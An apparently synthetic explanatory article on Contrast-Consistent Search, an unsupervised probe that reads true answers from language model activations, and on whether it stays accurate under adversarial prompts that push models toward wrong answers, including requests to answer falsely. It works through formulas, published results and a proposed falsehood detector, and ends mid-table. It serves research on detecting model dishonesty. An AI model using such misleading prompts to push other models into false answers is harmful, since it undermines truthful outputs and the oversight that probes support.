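# Do unsupervised truth probes stay accurate when a prompt makes a language model answer wrongly?

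## How Contrast-Consistent Search reads an answer from activations

A language model can answer a question falsely even when its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, contain enough information to identify the true answer. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is a method for recovering the true answer from those activations without using examples marked true or false or the model's outputs. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) and reported that it stayed accurate when a misleading prefix made one model's answers worse.

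They wanted such a method because of how developers train language models. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to produce text people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. A larger model does not obviously help, because the fault is in the training objective, and human labels do not help where the humans are wrong. If the activations still encode the right answer, a method that finds it without labels would avoid both problems.

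### Activations and answers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The hidden states are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations while leaving the model unchanged. The probes here are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. A supervised probe learns its weights from correct labels, and its accuracy estimates how much information the activations contain about the right answer. This information is the model's latent knowledge, whether or not the output expresses it, though calling it knowledge does not mean that the model believes anything.

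The natural comparison is with the model's zero-shot answer, which is the possible answer it gives the higher probability when the prompt contains no worked examples. Several recent papers describe a large gap between the answers read from a model's activations and the answers it outputs. In an extreme case, *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a model that failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although its scores ranked that answer above every incorrect candidate. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous from benign medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous case had a 98.2% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen benign one. The model's written responses caught only 45.1% of the hazards.

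The paper reports the difference between those figures as a gap of 53 percentage points, which is hard to interpret because a detection rate depends on a threshold and AUROC, which measures ranking, does not. A model's output could rank the cases well and still miss half the hazards because the model flags too few cases. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a logic task, judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A classifier on the activations of layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, while the model's answers barely reflected the difference. The information was lost only at the last step, where the model turns its internal state into an answer. The paper connects this loss to a known fault of prompted models, a consistent bias toward one answer word over another.

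A fair test of a probe therefore has to correct the model's output for that preference first. Burns and colleagues chose "yes" only when its score exceeded the score for "no" by a margin, which they set so that both answers came out equally often. This calibrated zero-shot answer was about five percentage points more accurate than the raw one, and it is the baseline to compare CCS against.

### From a question to two vectors

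CCS begins with a set of yes-no questions, without their answers. The experimenter turns each question $q_i$ into a contrast pair of texts, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Other labels also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Exactly one text in each pair must be true, but the experimenter does not need to know which.

The model then processes the two texts separately. CCS takes the hidden state at the last token of each text, because by then the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer. Burns and colleagues used the last layer in their main experiments. The resulting vectors are $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

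These vectors differ in two ways that matter. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. The difference in wording is the same in every pair, so a method without labels would find it at once and stop there. To remove it, CCS computes the mean $\mu^+$ of all the "yes" vectors and the mean $\mu^-$ of all the "no" vectors, and subtracts each mean from its own group:

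$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Every text in the "yes" group contains the word "Yes", so subtracting the group's mean removes that word's effect. Differences due to truth remain, because "yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. In an early version of their paper, Burns and colleagues say that CCS does not work at all without this subtraction. They also rescale the vectors, which matters less.

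Subtracting the mean assumes that "yes" and "no" are each the right answer about equally often. Suppose the model has a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate, with every true statement at +1 and every false one at −1. If "yes" is right for half the questions, the mean of the "yes" group along this direction is zero and subtraction changes nothing. If "yes" is right for all of them, the mean is +1, and subtraction moves every statement to zero, which removes the difference CCS needs to find. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes this argument and tests it. On film reviews, accuracy fell considerably once the split between the two answers reached 20/80, and on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it held up until about 10/90. Burns and colleagues trained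 CCS without labels, but their published results still depend on known answers because they balanced all their datasets, which requires labels.

Subtracting the means also leaves in place any other difference that varies from pair to pair. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found a clear example in COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. The two texts in a pair contrasted most strongly along a direction that tracked whether the proposed answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. A direction with weaker contrast predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

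### The two losses

The probe turns a normalised vector into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, which is also the candidate truth direction, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A supervised probe would adjust $\theta$ and $b$ to match the labels, but CCS has no labels, so it uses two properties of truth instead.

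A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to one. The consistency loss penalises departures from this:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2$$

One of the two statements should also be clearly false. The confidence loss penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2$$

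CCS adds the two losses, averages the sum over all pairs, and searches for the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimize this average. Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

If the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2, the two add up to 1.1. This is 0.1 more than 1, so the consistency loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2, which is 0.04. The table compares this pair with some others.

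| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input has zero consistency loss but is useless, and only the confidence loss penalizes it. The consistency loss is needed to penalize a probe that outputs 0 for every input, since its confidence loss is zero. The last row shows the lowest loss a probe can reach if it ignores its input, which is 0.20. An average loss well below that means the probe is using some difference between the activations within the pairs.

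To answer a question, CCS combines its two readings. The probability of "yes" is $p(x^+)$ on one reading and $1 - p(x^-)$ on the other, and the method takes their average:

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]$$

For the cats this is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85, and the answer is "yes" because 0.85 is above one half.

It is tempting to take 0.85 as the model's degree of belief. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, advise against it. The average exceeds one half exactly when $p(x^+)$ is larger than $p(x^-)$, and since the sigmoid always rises, that happens exactly when

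$$\theta^{\top}\left(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\right) > 0$$

The constant $b$ cancels out, as does anything else that shifts both vectors by the same amount. The difference between the two texts of a pair decides the answer, so the absolute values of the probabilities can be badly off without making the answer wrong. Fry and colleagues fitted probes to two parts of one model, UnifiedQA, on a set of yes-no questions. The probe with the more confident-looking outputs was right 52.3% of the time, while the one with the less confident outputs was right 97.8% of the time.

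The confidence loss does more than rule out the useless answer of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution by other means, dropped the confidence loss, and trained probes on Llama-2-7b with statements about which country a city is in. Average accuracy was 67%, against 99% for ordinary CCS. When they kept the confidence loss and dropped the consistency loss instead, it was 98%. They argue that the confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and that in a well-made set of contrast pairs the difference between true and false is often one of these. Consistency under negation therefore accounts for less of CCS's success than its name suggests, and much depends on truth being a prominent difference in the data.

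Where it is less prominent, the result can depend on the probe's random starting point. On SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem obtained accuracies from 49% to 90% by changing only the starting point, whereas every start gave 99% on the statements about cities. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the probe has found truth, since Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that other features can satisfy the same loss.

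### Which side means "true"

Suppose a probe gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.1. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ swaps these two values. Each pair still adds up to one and its smaller value is still 0.1, so the loss is the same. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups, but the experimenter can't tell from the loss which group is "yes".

Burns and colleagues computed test-set accuracy under both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the probe's outputs, and reported the higher figure. This uses the test labels, but only to choose between the two assignments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) scores CCS the same way.

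As a result, accuracy can never fall below 50%, so 50% is a poor baseline. Fry and colleagues used a better one, untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 63.9% over five datasets. CCS averaged 71.1% and a supervised probe 86.7%. Some of the 63.9% presumably comes from the choice of side, and some from how easy these datasets are to separate.

The choice of labelling matters more when a prompt pushes the model towards false answers. An experimenter might fit a new probe on such prompts and again pick whichever labelling scores better. A probe that always followed the false answer would then score 100%, because reversing its labels would turn every wrong answer into a right one. Choosing the labelling beforehand, on ordinary prompts, avoids this problem.

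Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell, without labels, which of CCS's two groups holds the true statements, though they did not use it for their main results. If CCS puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false too. Whichever group CCS puts the joined statement in is then the false one. This works only if the model can handle conjunctions. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, also uses conjunctions to identify the true group, which makes CCS fully unsupervised.

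### Results on ordinary prompts in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. For each dataset they used about nine prompts, most of them taken or lightly adapted from earlier work by other researchers, and averaged over them. One of the models, T0, had already trained on nine of the ten datasets, so they left it out of the averages. The other five gave these accuracies, in per cent:

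| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler variant. It takes the difference between the two normalised vectors in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their top principal component). It then answers according to whether a pair's difference falls above or below zero along that direction. This variant averaged 70.1%, which fits the conclusion of Fry and colleagues that the method's success comes more from the contrast pairs than from any particular loss.

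CCS's four-point lead over the calibrated answer is modest, and more than half of it comes from T5, where CCS gained nearly 13 points; on RoBERTa it lost two. But CCS's accuracy varied about half as much as the calibrated answer's across prompt wordings. CCS also transferred between tasks: a probe fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which would be surprising if it had only learned a quirk of product reviews.

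The gap to the supervised probe is larger, at 12.5 points. Burns and colleagues treat the supervised figure as a ceiling, which would mean the activations contained a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS did not find. They say CCS can work only if the model is capable of evaluating whether the text is true and actually does so while processing it. They add that nobody knows exactly when these conditions hold.

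All these models are now old, and only GPT-J has the decoder-only design common in later chat models. CCS scored 61.7% on it. Later scores on harder material are not much better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports 67% on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), 63% on questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 53% on the Alpaca benchmark, even after choosing the best layer and the better side.

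### The argument from misleading prompts

High accuracy on ordinary prompts cannot show that a probe reads anything beyond the output. Where the model mostly answers correctly, a probe that simply copied its answers would score well too. Burns and colleagues therefore turned to adversarial prompts, meaning text added to a question in order to make the output wrong. They expected such a prompt to change what the model says without affecting its latent knowledge. If the probe goes on giving the right answer, it must be getting it from somewhere other than the output. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

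1. The adversarial prompt makes the model's output wrong.
2. The prompt leaves the model's knowledge of the right answer unchanged.
3. The probe stays accurate under the prompt.
4. Therefore the probe reads what the model knows and not what it outputs.

An experimenter can check premises 1 and 3 by counting correct answers with and without the added text. Premise 2, which Burns and colleagues offered as an intuition, is about what happens inside the model, so counting answers cannot establish it.

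## The first test: a prefix of wrong answers (2022)

Burns and colleagues put the same prefix of seven badly answered questions before every prompt to make the models answer wrongly. According to the answers, human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, Abraham Lincoln of the Social Democratic Party of Germany was president in 1955, telescopes work by beams that come out of the eye, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Two of the questions have no right answer: what the square root of a banana is (the prefix gives 42) and how many squigs are in a bonk (3). The usual question, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, follows the prefix.

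They expected this to work because language models learn to continue text whether or not it is true. After several false answers, another false answer is a likely continuation, so a model that imitates the earlier answers should get the next question wrong even if it could have answered correctly. They presented the experiment as an initial proof of concept.

### Results by model

The prefix had a large effect on the answers of only one model, UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further to answer questions. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.5 points, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without the prefix and then with it. The mean again leaves out T0.

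| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 86.1 → 86.3 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 78.1 → 79.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 89.8 → 90.1 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 | 90.5 → 90.3 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 → 65.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 83.7 → 84.3 |

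Burns and colleagues estimate the standard error of these averages at no more than about 0.8 points. UnifiedQA's drop is far too large to be sampling noise. CCS's 1.7-point gain is too small to mean much, and the important result is that its accuracy did not fall.

The UnifiedQA results also show that the CCS probe did more than reproduce the model's output. With the prefix, the probe was right on 83.8% of the questions and the output on 70.9%, so the probe was right and the output wrong on at least 12.9% of all questions. Those questions make up at least 44% of the output's errors. Without the prefix, the same subtraction gives a minimum of only 1.7% of all questions.

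The other models add little support. After the prefix, GPT-J's answers improved by three points and RoBERTa's by one. DeBERTa is a mild counterexample, since its answers lost 0.8 points while CCS lost 3.1, which erased CCS's lead. The paper's introduction reports that the prefix lowered zero-shot accuracy but not CCS accuracy. This is true of UnifiedQA and of the mean across models, but CCS's mean accuracy held steady only because gains on T5 and UnifiedQA offset the loss on DeBERTa.

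A blog post, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, objects that the prefix failed to mislead five of the six models. Either CCS had withstood a problem that rarely occurs, or the experiment had not shown whether CCS was robust. The second reading seems right for most of the models, because a probe can't demonstrate resistance to a prompt that doesn't mislead the model's output either. The positive evidence is the UnifiedQA result, with some weak support from T5, whose answers were not far above chance even without the prefix.

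### Encoder and decoder

UnifiedQA, T5 and T0 each have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer token by token. Burns and colleagues tried CCS on both and used whichever generally gave the lower loss, a choice that needs no labels. They used the encoder for UnifiedQA and T5 and the decoder for T0.

For UnifiedQA, the result depended on whether CCS used the encoder's or the decoder's hidden states. With the decoder's, the prefix cut CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop of 7.5 points, which is nearly as large as the drop for the model's own output. If the decoder had been chosen on the basis of the loss, the same experiment would have counted as evidence that a misleading prompt makes the probe less accurate as well as the model's answers.

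Burns and colleagues conclude that layers further from the output are more robust and less correlated with it. They also found that CCS did better in the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA than at the end, even without the prefix. But the comparison between encoder and decoder changes more than the distance from the output. To read the encoder's hidden states, they fed it the whole text, including the proposed answer, and ignored the decoder. To read the decoder's hidden states, they gave the prefix and the question to the encoder and the proposed answer to the decoder. The drop could come from this change of format as well as from the position of the hidden states.

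The drop also does not show that the decoder had lost the information. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger added distracting text after the proposed answer, such as "Mark for this question:". At the last layer of GPT-J, this made CCS much less accurate but did not affect a supervised probe, so the information was still there and CCS had failed to find it. CCS did better eight layers earlier. On UnifiedQA's encoder, the added text made no difference at either depth. A supervised probe on UnifiedQA's decoder could show whether the misleading prefix had a similar effect there, but Burns and colleagues' table gives supervised results with the prefix only for the encoder, their main setting.

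In the encoder, the robustness seems to come more from the activations than from CCS. The supervised probe's accuracy stayed at about 90%. Another unsupervised method, which looks for a direction that separates the contrast pairs into two clusters, rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, although the variant based on the top principal component fell from 78.8% to 76.7%. It would help to know how an untrained probe performs with the prefix. Roger found that random directions averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, and if they were equally robust to the prefix, the result would be little evidence about CCS in particular.

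Burns and colleagues also give evidence, without using misleading text, that CCS does not depend on the output. They took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words and gave it Amazon reviews with the label, "positive" or "negative", placed before the review. The output at the last token therefore need not express the sentiment, and a calibrated answer computed from it was right 71.6% of the time. CCS, using the hidden state at the same token, reached 93.7%. The gap is large, but it comes from a single easy dataset. It shows that a probe can find an answer when the output is uninformative, but not that it can do so when the prompt makes the output wrong.

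### Refitted or frozen

What the UnifiedQA result means depends on how Burns and colleagues trained the probe. They may have fitted it on ordinary prompts and applied it unchanged to prefixed ones (a frozen probe), or refitted it on prefixed prompts.

If a frozen probe stays accurate, the direction that separated true from false on ordinary prompts still does so when the prefix is present. A developer would need this to fit a probe in advance and use it to check a model that someone else may be misleading. If a refitted probe is accurate, we learn only that the method can find a direction that works on the new activations, and the truth direction may have moved. Refitting also requires a set of questions that all carry the misleading text.

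The paper never states whether the probe was refitted for the prefixed prompts or kept frozen. Several details suggest refitting. The researchers' general procedure was to train on one part of a dataset and test on the rest, and the caption to the table of prefix results says the setting is the same as in the main experiment. An appendix also says that they added either the prefix or nothing to each text and then computed the hidden states for CCS. But the main text says only that they evaluated CCS "on these examples", which would also describe a frozen probe.

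Burns's later comments make refitting a little more likely. In a reply to Roger's post, he wrote that he did not think the distinction between training and test data was essential for an unsupervised method, because one can always add the new examples to the training data. Doing so is reasonable if the aim is to answer a fixed set of hard questions, but it does not help a developer who wants to check a single answer as the model gives it.

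Normalisation makes the test easier for either kind of probe. Suppose the prefix adds the same vector $c$ to the activations of every "yes" text. The mean of the group then moves by $c$ as well, and the subtraction cancels it:

$$\left(\phi(x_i^+) + c\right) - \left(\mu^+ + c\right) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+ = \tilde\phi(x_i^+)$$

The same holds for the "no" texts, even if their shift is different. As long as the experimenter computes the means from prefixed prompts, only effects that vary from question to question can hurt CCS. Calibration gives the output similar protection, so this does not make the comparison unfair. If the prefix pushes every answer towards "yes" by the same amount, calibration removes the push. UnifiedQA's 9.5-point drop was measured after that correction.

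The released code has faults that could affect these figures. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of errors in the two versions that Burns and colleagues published, notes that the code normalised each dataset before splitting it into training and test questions, so the means were computed partly from test questions. The list also notes that one version wrongly added a space and an end-of-text token after GPT-J's answers. Since Roger found that CCS on GPT-J is sensitive to the last tokens of the text, GPT-J's row in the table deserves less trust than the others. Neither fault obviously favours the prefixed prompts over the ordinary ones.

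### Imitation or confusion

The argument's first premise, that the prompt makes the output wrong, holds for UnifiedQA in that the model gave more wrong answers. But Burns and colleagues had hoped the model would imitate the falsehoods in the prefix while "knowing" better, and their control experiment casts doubt on this. When they filled the prefix with correct answers, the models behaved in much the same way. They report this in a footnote and an appendix, without accuracy figures, and say that the prefix may lower accuracy simply because it is unlike the text the model was trained on.

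They add that the result agrees with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), in which Min and colleagues found that wrong labels in a prompt's worked examples often do little harm. If so, a prefix of false examples is a poor way to make a model answer wrongly.

To see how the prefix affected UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues looked at the 100 tokens the model gave the highest probability after film reviews. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative", and their synonyms also ranked high. With the prefix, the two labels were still among the 100, but their probability had fallen relative to tokens unrelated to the review. Many of these were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was producing false text by imitating its context.

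The shift in probability towards number tokens does show that UnifiedQA imitated the form of the earlier answers. But a number is not a false judgement of a film, and a prefix of correct answers that contained numbers might have had the same effect. Number tokens also don't affect the accuracy figures, which depend only on the scores of the two labels. The shift shows that the prefix distracted UnifiedQA from the task, but it doesn't explain why the model chose the wrong label more often.

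The size of the drop is also consistent with confusion. A model that had learned to answer falsely would score below 50%, while a confused model's accuracy would drift towards 50%. UnifiedQA still answered 70.9% of the questions correctly, so it may have been confused or had a weak tendency to imitate the wrong answers, but it had not generally switched to false answers.

If confusion is the right explanation, the experiment still shows that CCS can recover answers from the encoder when the output has become less reliable. It is much weaker evidence about a model that gives a false answer because the context calls for one. That false answer might be a prominent feature of the activations, and a prefix that only distracts the model doesn't test whether the probe would find it instead of the true answer.

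Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test CCS on models that actively lie or deceive, because they knew of no suitable experimental set-up. They expected that the method might need changes to ensure that it recovers whether a text is true rather than what the model says about it. In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns writes that the results do not show that CCS could detect lying in a game such as Diplomacy, where players can gain by deceiving each other, and that he would like to see tests in which models lie more explicitly. Experiments in 2023 moved in that direction by using prompts that requested the wrong answer or included it.

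## Stronger prompts: asking for, or naming, the wrong answer (2023)

Asking directly for the wrong answer misleads some models far more than a list of absurd examples does. Nandi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting*, tried such requests on the same families of models that Burns and colleagues had used, apart from T0. One of their prompts lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 85% to 27%, but lowered that of CCS only from 81% to 80%. The 2022 prefix had lowered the same model's accuracy by less than ten points. Their blog post is still the most direct test of whether CCS stays accurate when a prompt makes a model answer wrongly, though its results on other models are much less favourable to CCS.

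### Four prompts and a frozen probe

The experiment used four prompts. "Ask Prefix" puts a request for the incorrect answer before the question, and "Ask Suffix" puts it after. "Incorrect Prefix" puts the wrong answer itself before the question, without requesting it or indicating whether it is right. For example, the word "negative" might appear before a glowing film review. "Correct Prefix" does the same with the right answer. Nandi and colleagues needed labels to write the prompts that name an answer, but they still trained CCS without labels.

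Correct Prefix is a useful control because it helps show whether a model is copying, meaning that its output moves towards whichever answer the prompt names. In 2022, a similar control suggested that the prefix had confused the models rather than led them to imitate falsehoods. In 2023, naming either answer affected every model in the analysis, and Nandi and colleagues describe Correct Prefix as leading the model to the correct answer.

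They fitted CCS on ordinary prompts, then froze it and applied it to the altered ones, whereas the 2022 paper doesn't make clear whether its probe was frozen. They compared CCS with three other ways of answering the same questions: the model's calibrated zero-shot answer, a supervised probe trained with labels on ordinary prompts and also frozen, and the average of 100 probes with random weights, a baseline that the 2022 test lacked. They calculated every figure separately for each dataset and then took the mean.

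Nandi and colleagues do not specify whether the means that CCS subtracts came from the ordinary prompts or the altered ones, which affects how a developer could use the result. If they came from the altered prompts, even a frozen probe needs a batch of questions that carry the same added text. If they came from the ordinary prompts, a developer could check a single question, but any constant shift that the added text causes between "yes" and "no" would remain and could change the probe's answers.

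### Results by model

GPT-J answered only 52.4% of ordinary questions correctly, and its accuracy hardly changed under any prompt. Nandi and colleagues left it out of the analysis because a model close to guessing has almost no accuracy to lose. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the only decoder-only model in the experiment. Fry and colleagues found that CCS also had trouble with another decoder-only model, GPT-Neo, where it averaged 55.1% on ordinary prompts, slightly below the 56.0% of random probes. Bashkansky and colleagues treat this weakness as a general problem of CCS on models that generate text one token after another, and report some success in reducing it.

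For each of the other four models, at least one prompt lowered output accuracy by more than 25 points, to below 50%. The position of the request mattered a good deal, as the table shows.

| Added text | Models whose output it affected |
|---|---|
| Request for the wrong answer, before the question | UnifiedQA, T5 |
| Request for the wrong answer, after the question | UnifiedQA, RoBERTa, DeBERTa |
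| Either answer named before the question | UnifiedQA, T5, RoBERTa, DeBERTa |

When the model's output became less accurate, CCS generally did too, but its accuracy fell less. The supervised probe followed the same pattern and stayed more accurate than CCS. Both usually remained better than guessing.

CCS was most stable on T5 and UnifiedQA. On UnifiedQA, each of the three misleading prompts reduced the output's accuracy to 55% or lower, while CCS stayed at or above 67%. CCS could still have lost up to 14 points on its worst prompt. It lost one point on Ask Prefix, the most favourable case. Since UnifiedQA derives from T5, Nandi and colleagues suggest that T5 may have a more prominent truth direction than the other models.

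The averages also combine datasets on which CCS performs very differently. Fry and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2023 experiment, report that with ordinary prompts, CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA's decoder ranges from 97.8% on BoolQ's yes-no questions to 59.2% on AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story. When CCS starts near chance, as on AG News, an unchanged score would not show that the probe can withstand a misleading prompt. An average that moves from 81% to 80% could include several such datasets, or a loss on one dataset offset by a gain on another.

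### An accuracy below 50%

Confusion alone would not push UnifiedQA's accuracy as low as 27%. The model must have distinguished wrong answers from right ones to choose the wrong ones so often. Burns and colleagues had wanted to test a model that answers falsely because of its prompt, and Ask Prefix produces one.

It also means that the output still contained a lot of information about the right answers. The output was right 27% of the time, so reversing each answer would have given 73% accuracy, against 80% for CCS. The probe therefore beats the reversed output by only 7 points, although it beats the original output by 53.

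Even 7 points is an upper limit. UnifiedQA may have followed the request on some datasets and ignored it on others. If it was still right 90% of the time on film reviews, say, reversing its answers there would be a mistake, and reversing only the datasets below 50% would give an average above 73%. In general, if the output's accuracy on dataset $j$ is $a_j$ and the mean over $n$ datasets is $\bar a$, then

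$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(a_j,\,1-a_j)\;\ge\;1-\bar a$$

The left-hand side scores the output as Burns and colleagues scored CCS.

The 53-point gap still matters to someone who doesn't know which prompts contain the request, because they can't tell when to reverse the output, while the frozen probe gives mostly right answers either way. But the gap is at most 7 points if it counts only information that is in the activations and missing from the output.

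On ordinary prompts, UnifiedQA's output was four points more accurate than CCS, but under Ask Prefix it was up to seven points less accurate, even after reversal. So besides turning right answers into wrong ones, the request made the output a less reliable guide to which answer was right, and CCS avoided most of that damage. Nandi and colleagues suggest that the added text affects the model but not the probe.

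A prompt that brings the output's accuracy close to 50% could provide better evidence for CCS than one that brings it to 27%. If the output is right 55% of the time, reversing it lowers its accuracy to 45%, so a probe that scored 67% on the same questions would still lead by 12 points. As before, though, the 55% might be an average over some datasets on which the model followed the request and others on which it did not.

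Nandi and colleagues describe CCS as using hidden states from the final layer, which could mean the final layer of UnifiedQA's encoder or its decoder. The difference matters because in 2022 the misleading prefix did not reduce CCS's accuracy on the encoder but lowered it by 7.5 points on the decoder. Stability on the decoder would be more impressive, because the decoder is already producing the model's answer.

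### When the probe follows the wrong answer

CCS had its worst result on DeBERTa. When the prompt named the wrong answer, accuracy fell below 31% for every method, including the model's output, CCS, the supervised probe and the random probes.

Like Burns and colleagues, Nandi and colleagues chose the assignment of "true" and "false" by its accuracy on the test set. If they had chosen again for the altered prompts, no dataset could have scored below 50%, so a score below 31% is possible only if they kept the assignment from the ordinary prompts.

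Choosing the assignment again would have given DeBERTa a CCS score above 69%, making a complete failure look like moderate robustness. Keeping the assignment also makes UnifiedQA's 80% more convincing, because a probe that had switched to the answer the prompt requested would have scored well below 50%.

DeBERTa's activations still separated the two answers, since reversing the predictions of any of the four methods would have given more than 69% accuracy. But the side that corresponded to "true" on ordinary prompts now mostly contained the answer named in the prompt.

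The supervised probe failed in the same way despite having learned from correct labels, so the problem was not specific to CCS. Fry and colleagues found that random probes averaged 72.9% on DeBERTa with ordinary prompts, after choosing the better assignment on each of five datasets. If a random probe falls from well above 50% to below 31% with its weights and assignment unchanged, the added text must have altered the activations along many directions at once. Possibly, many of the directions that separate right from wrong answers in DeBERTa reflect how well an answer fits the text before it. The right answer usually fits best on an ordinary question, but the wrong answer may fit better once the prompt has mentioned it.

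### Disagreement as a sign of falsehood

Nandi and colleagues propose using CCS as a falsehood detector for UnifiedQA, treating an output as false when the probe disagrees with it. To test this, they measured how often the two disagreed and how often CCS was right when they did.

| Prompt | Disagreement | CCS right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 51% |
| Ask Prefix | 70% | 86% |

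Under the other misleading prompts, CCS was right in more than 71% of disagreements. No other model showed such a strong effect.

These figures should be consistent with the accuracies. On a two-way question, exactly one side is right whenever the probe and the output disagree. If they disagree on a share $D$ of the questions, and CCS is right in a share $r$ of those cases, then CCS gains $Dr$ over the output and loses $D(1-r)$:

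$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{CCS}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{output}} = Dr - D(1-r) = D(2r-1)$$

For Ask Prefix, this gives 0.70 × 0.72, or about 50 points, which is close to the reported gap of 53. For ordinary prompts, it gives 0.24 × 0.02, so CCS should be about half a point more accurate than the output, but it was four points less accurate.

The mismatch probably comes from averaging over datasets. Suppose there were two datasets. On one, the probe and the output disagree on 4% of questions, and CCS is right in 62% of those cases. On the other, they disagree on 44%, and CCS is right in 40%. The averages are 24% and 51%, as in the table, yet CCS is about four points less accurate than the output overall. Most of the disagreements come from the second dataset, so CCS is right in only 42% of all disagreements. In the real experiment, the 24% disagreement rate and four-point deficit also imply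 42%. For a developer who picks a disagreement at random, this is a better estimate than 51% of the chance that CCS is right.

The 86% should be compared with a baseline of 73%, the share of questions UnifiedQA answered wrongly under Ask Prefix. Calling every answer false would be right 73% of the time and would catch every false answer. Calling an answer false only when the probe disagrees with it is right 86% of the time, but catches only about 82% of the false answers (0.70 × 0.86, divided by 0.73).

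On ordinary prompts, the detector could help decide which answers to check again, though not which to reject. The output was wrong on only 15% of ordinary questions, but when the probe disagreed with it, the chance of an error rose to somewhere between 42% and 51%. Nandi and colleagues call 51% no better than random guessing, which is true if the aim is to decide whether the probe or the output is right.

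In practice, a developer would not know which prompts were misleading, and most would probably be ordinary. Suppose 5% of 1,000 prompts contain the Ask Prefix request. Using the published rates, we would expect the following numbers.

| | Ordinary prompts | Ask Prefix | All |
|---|---|---|---|
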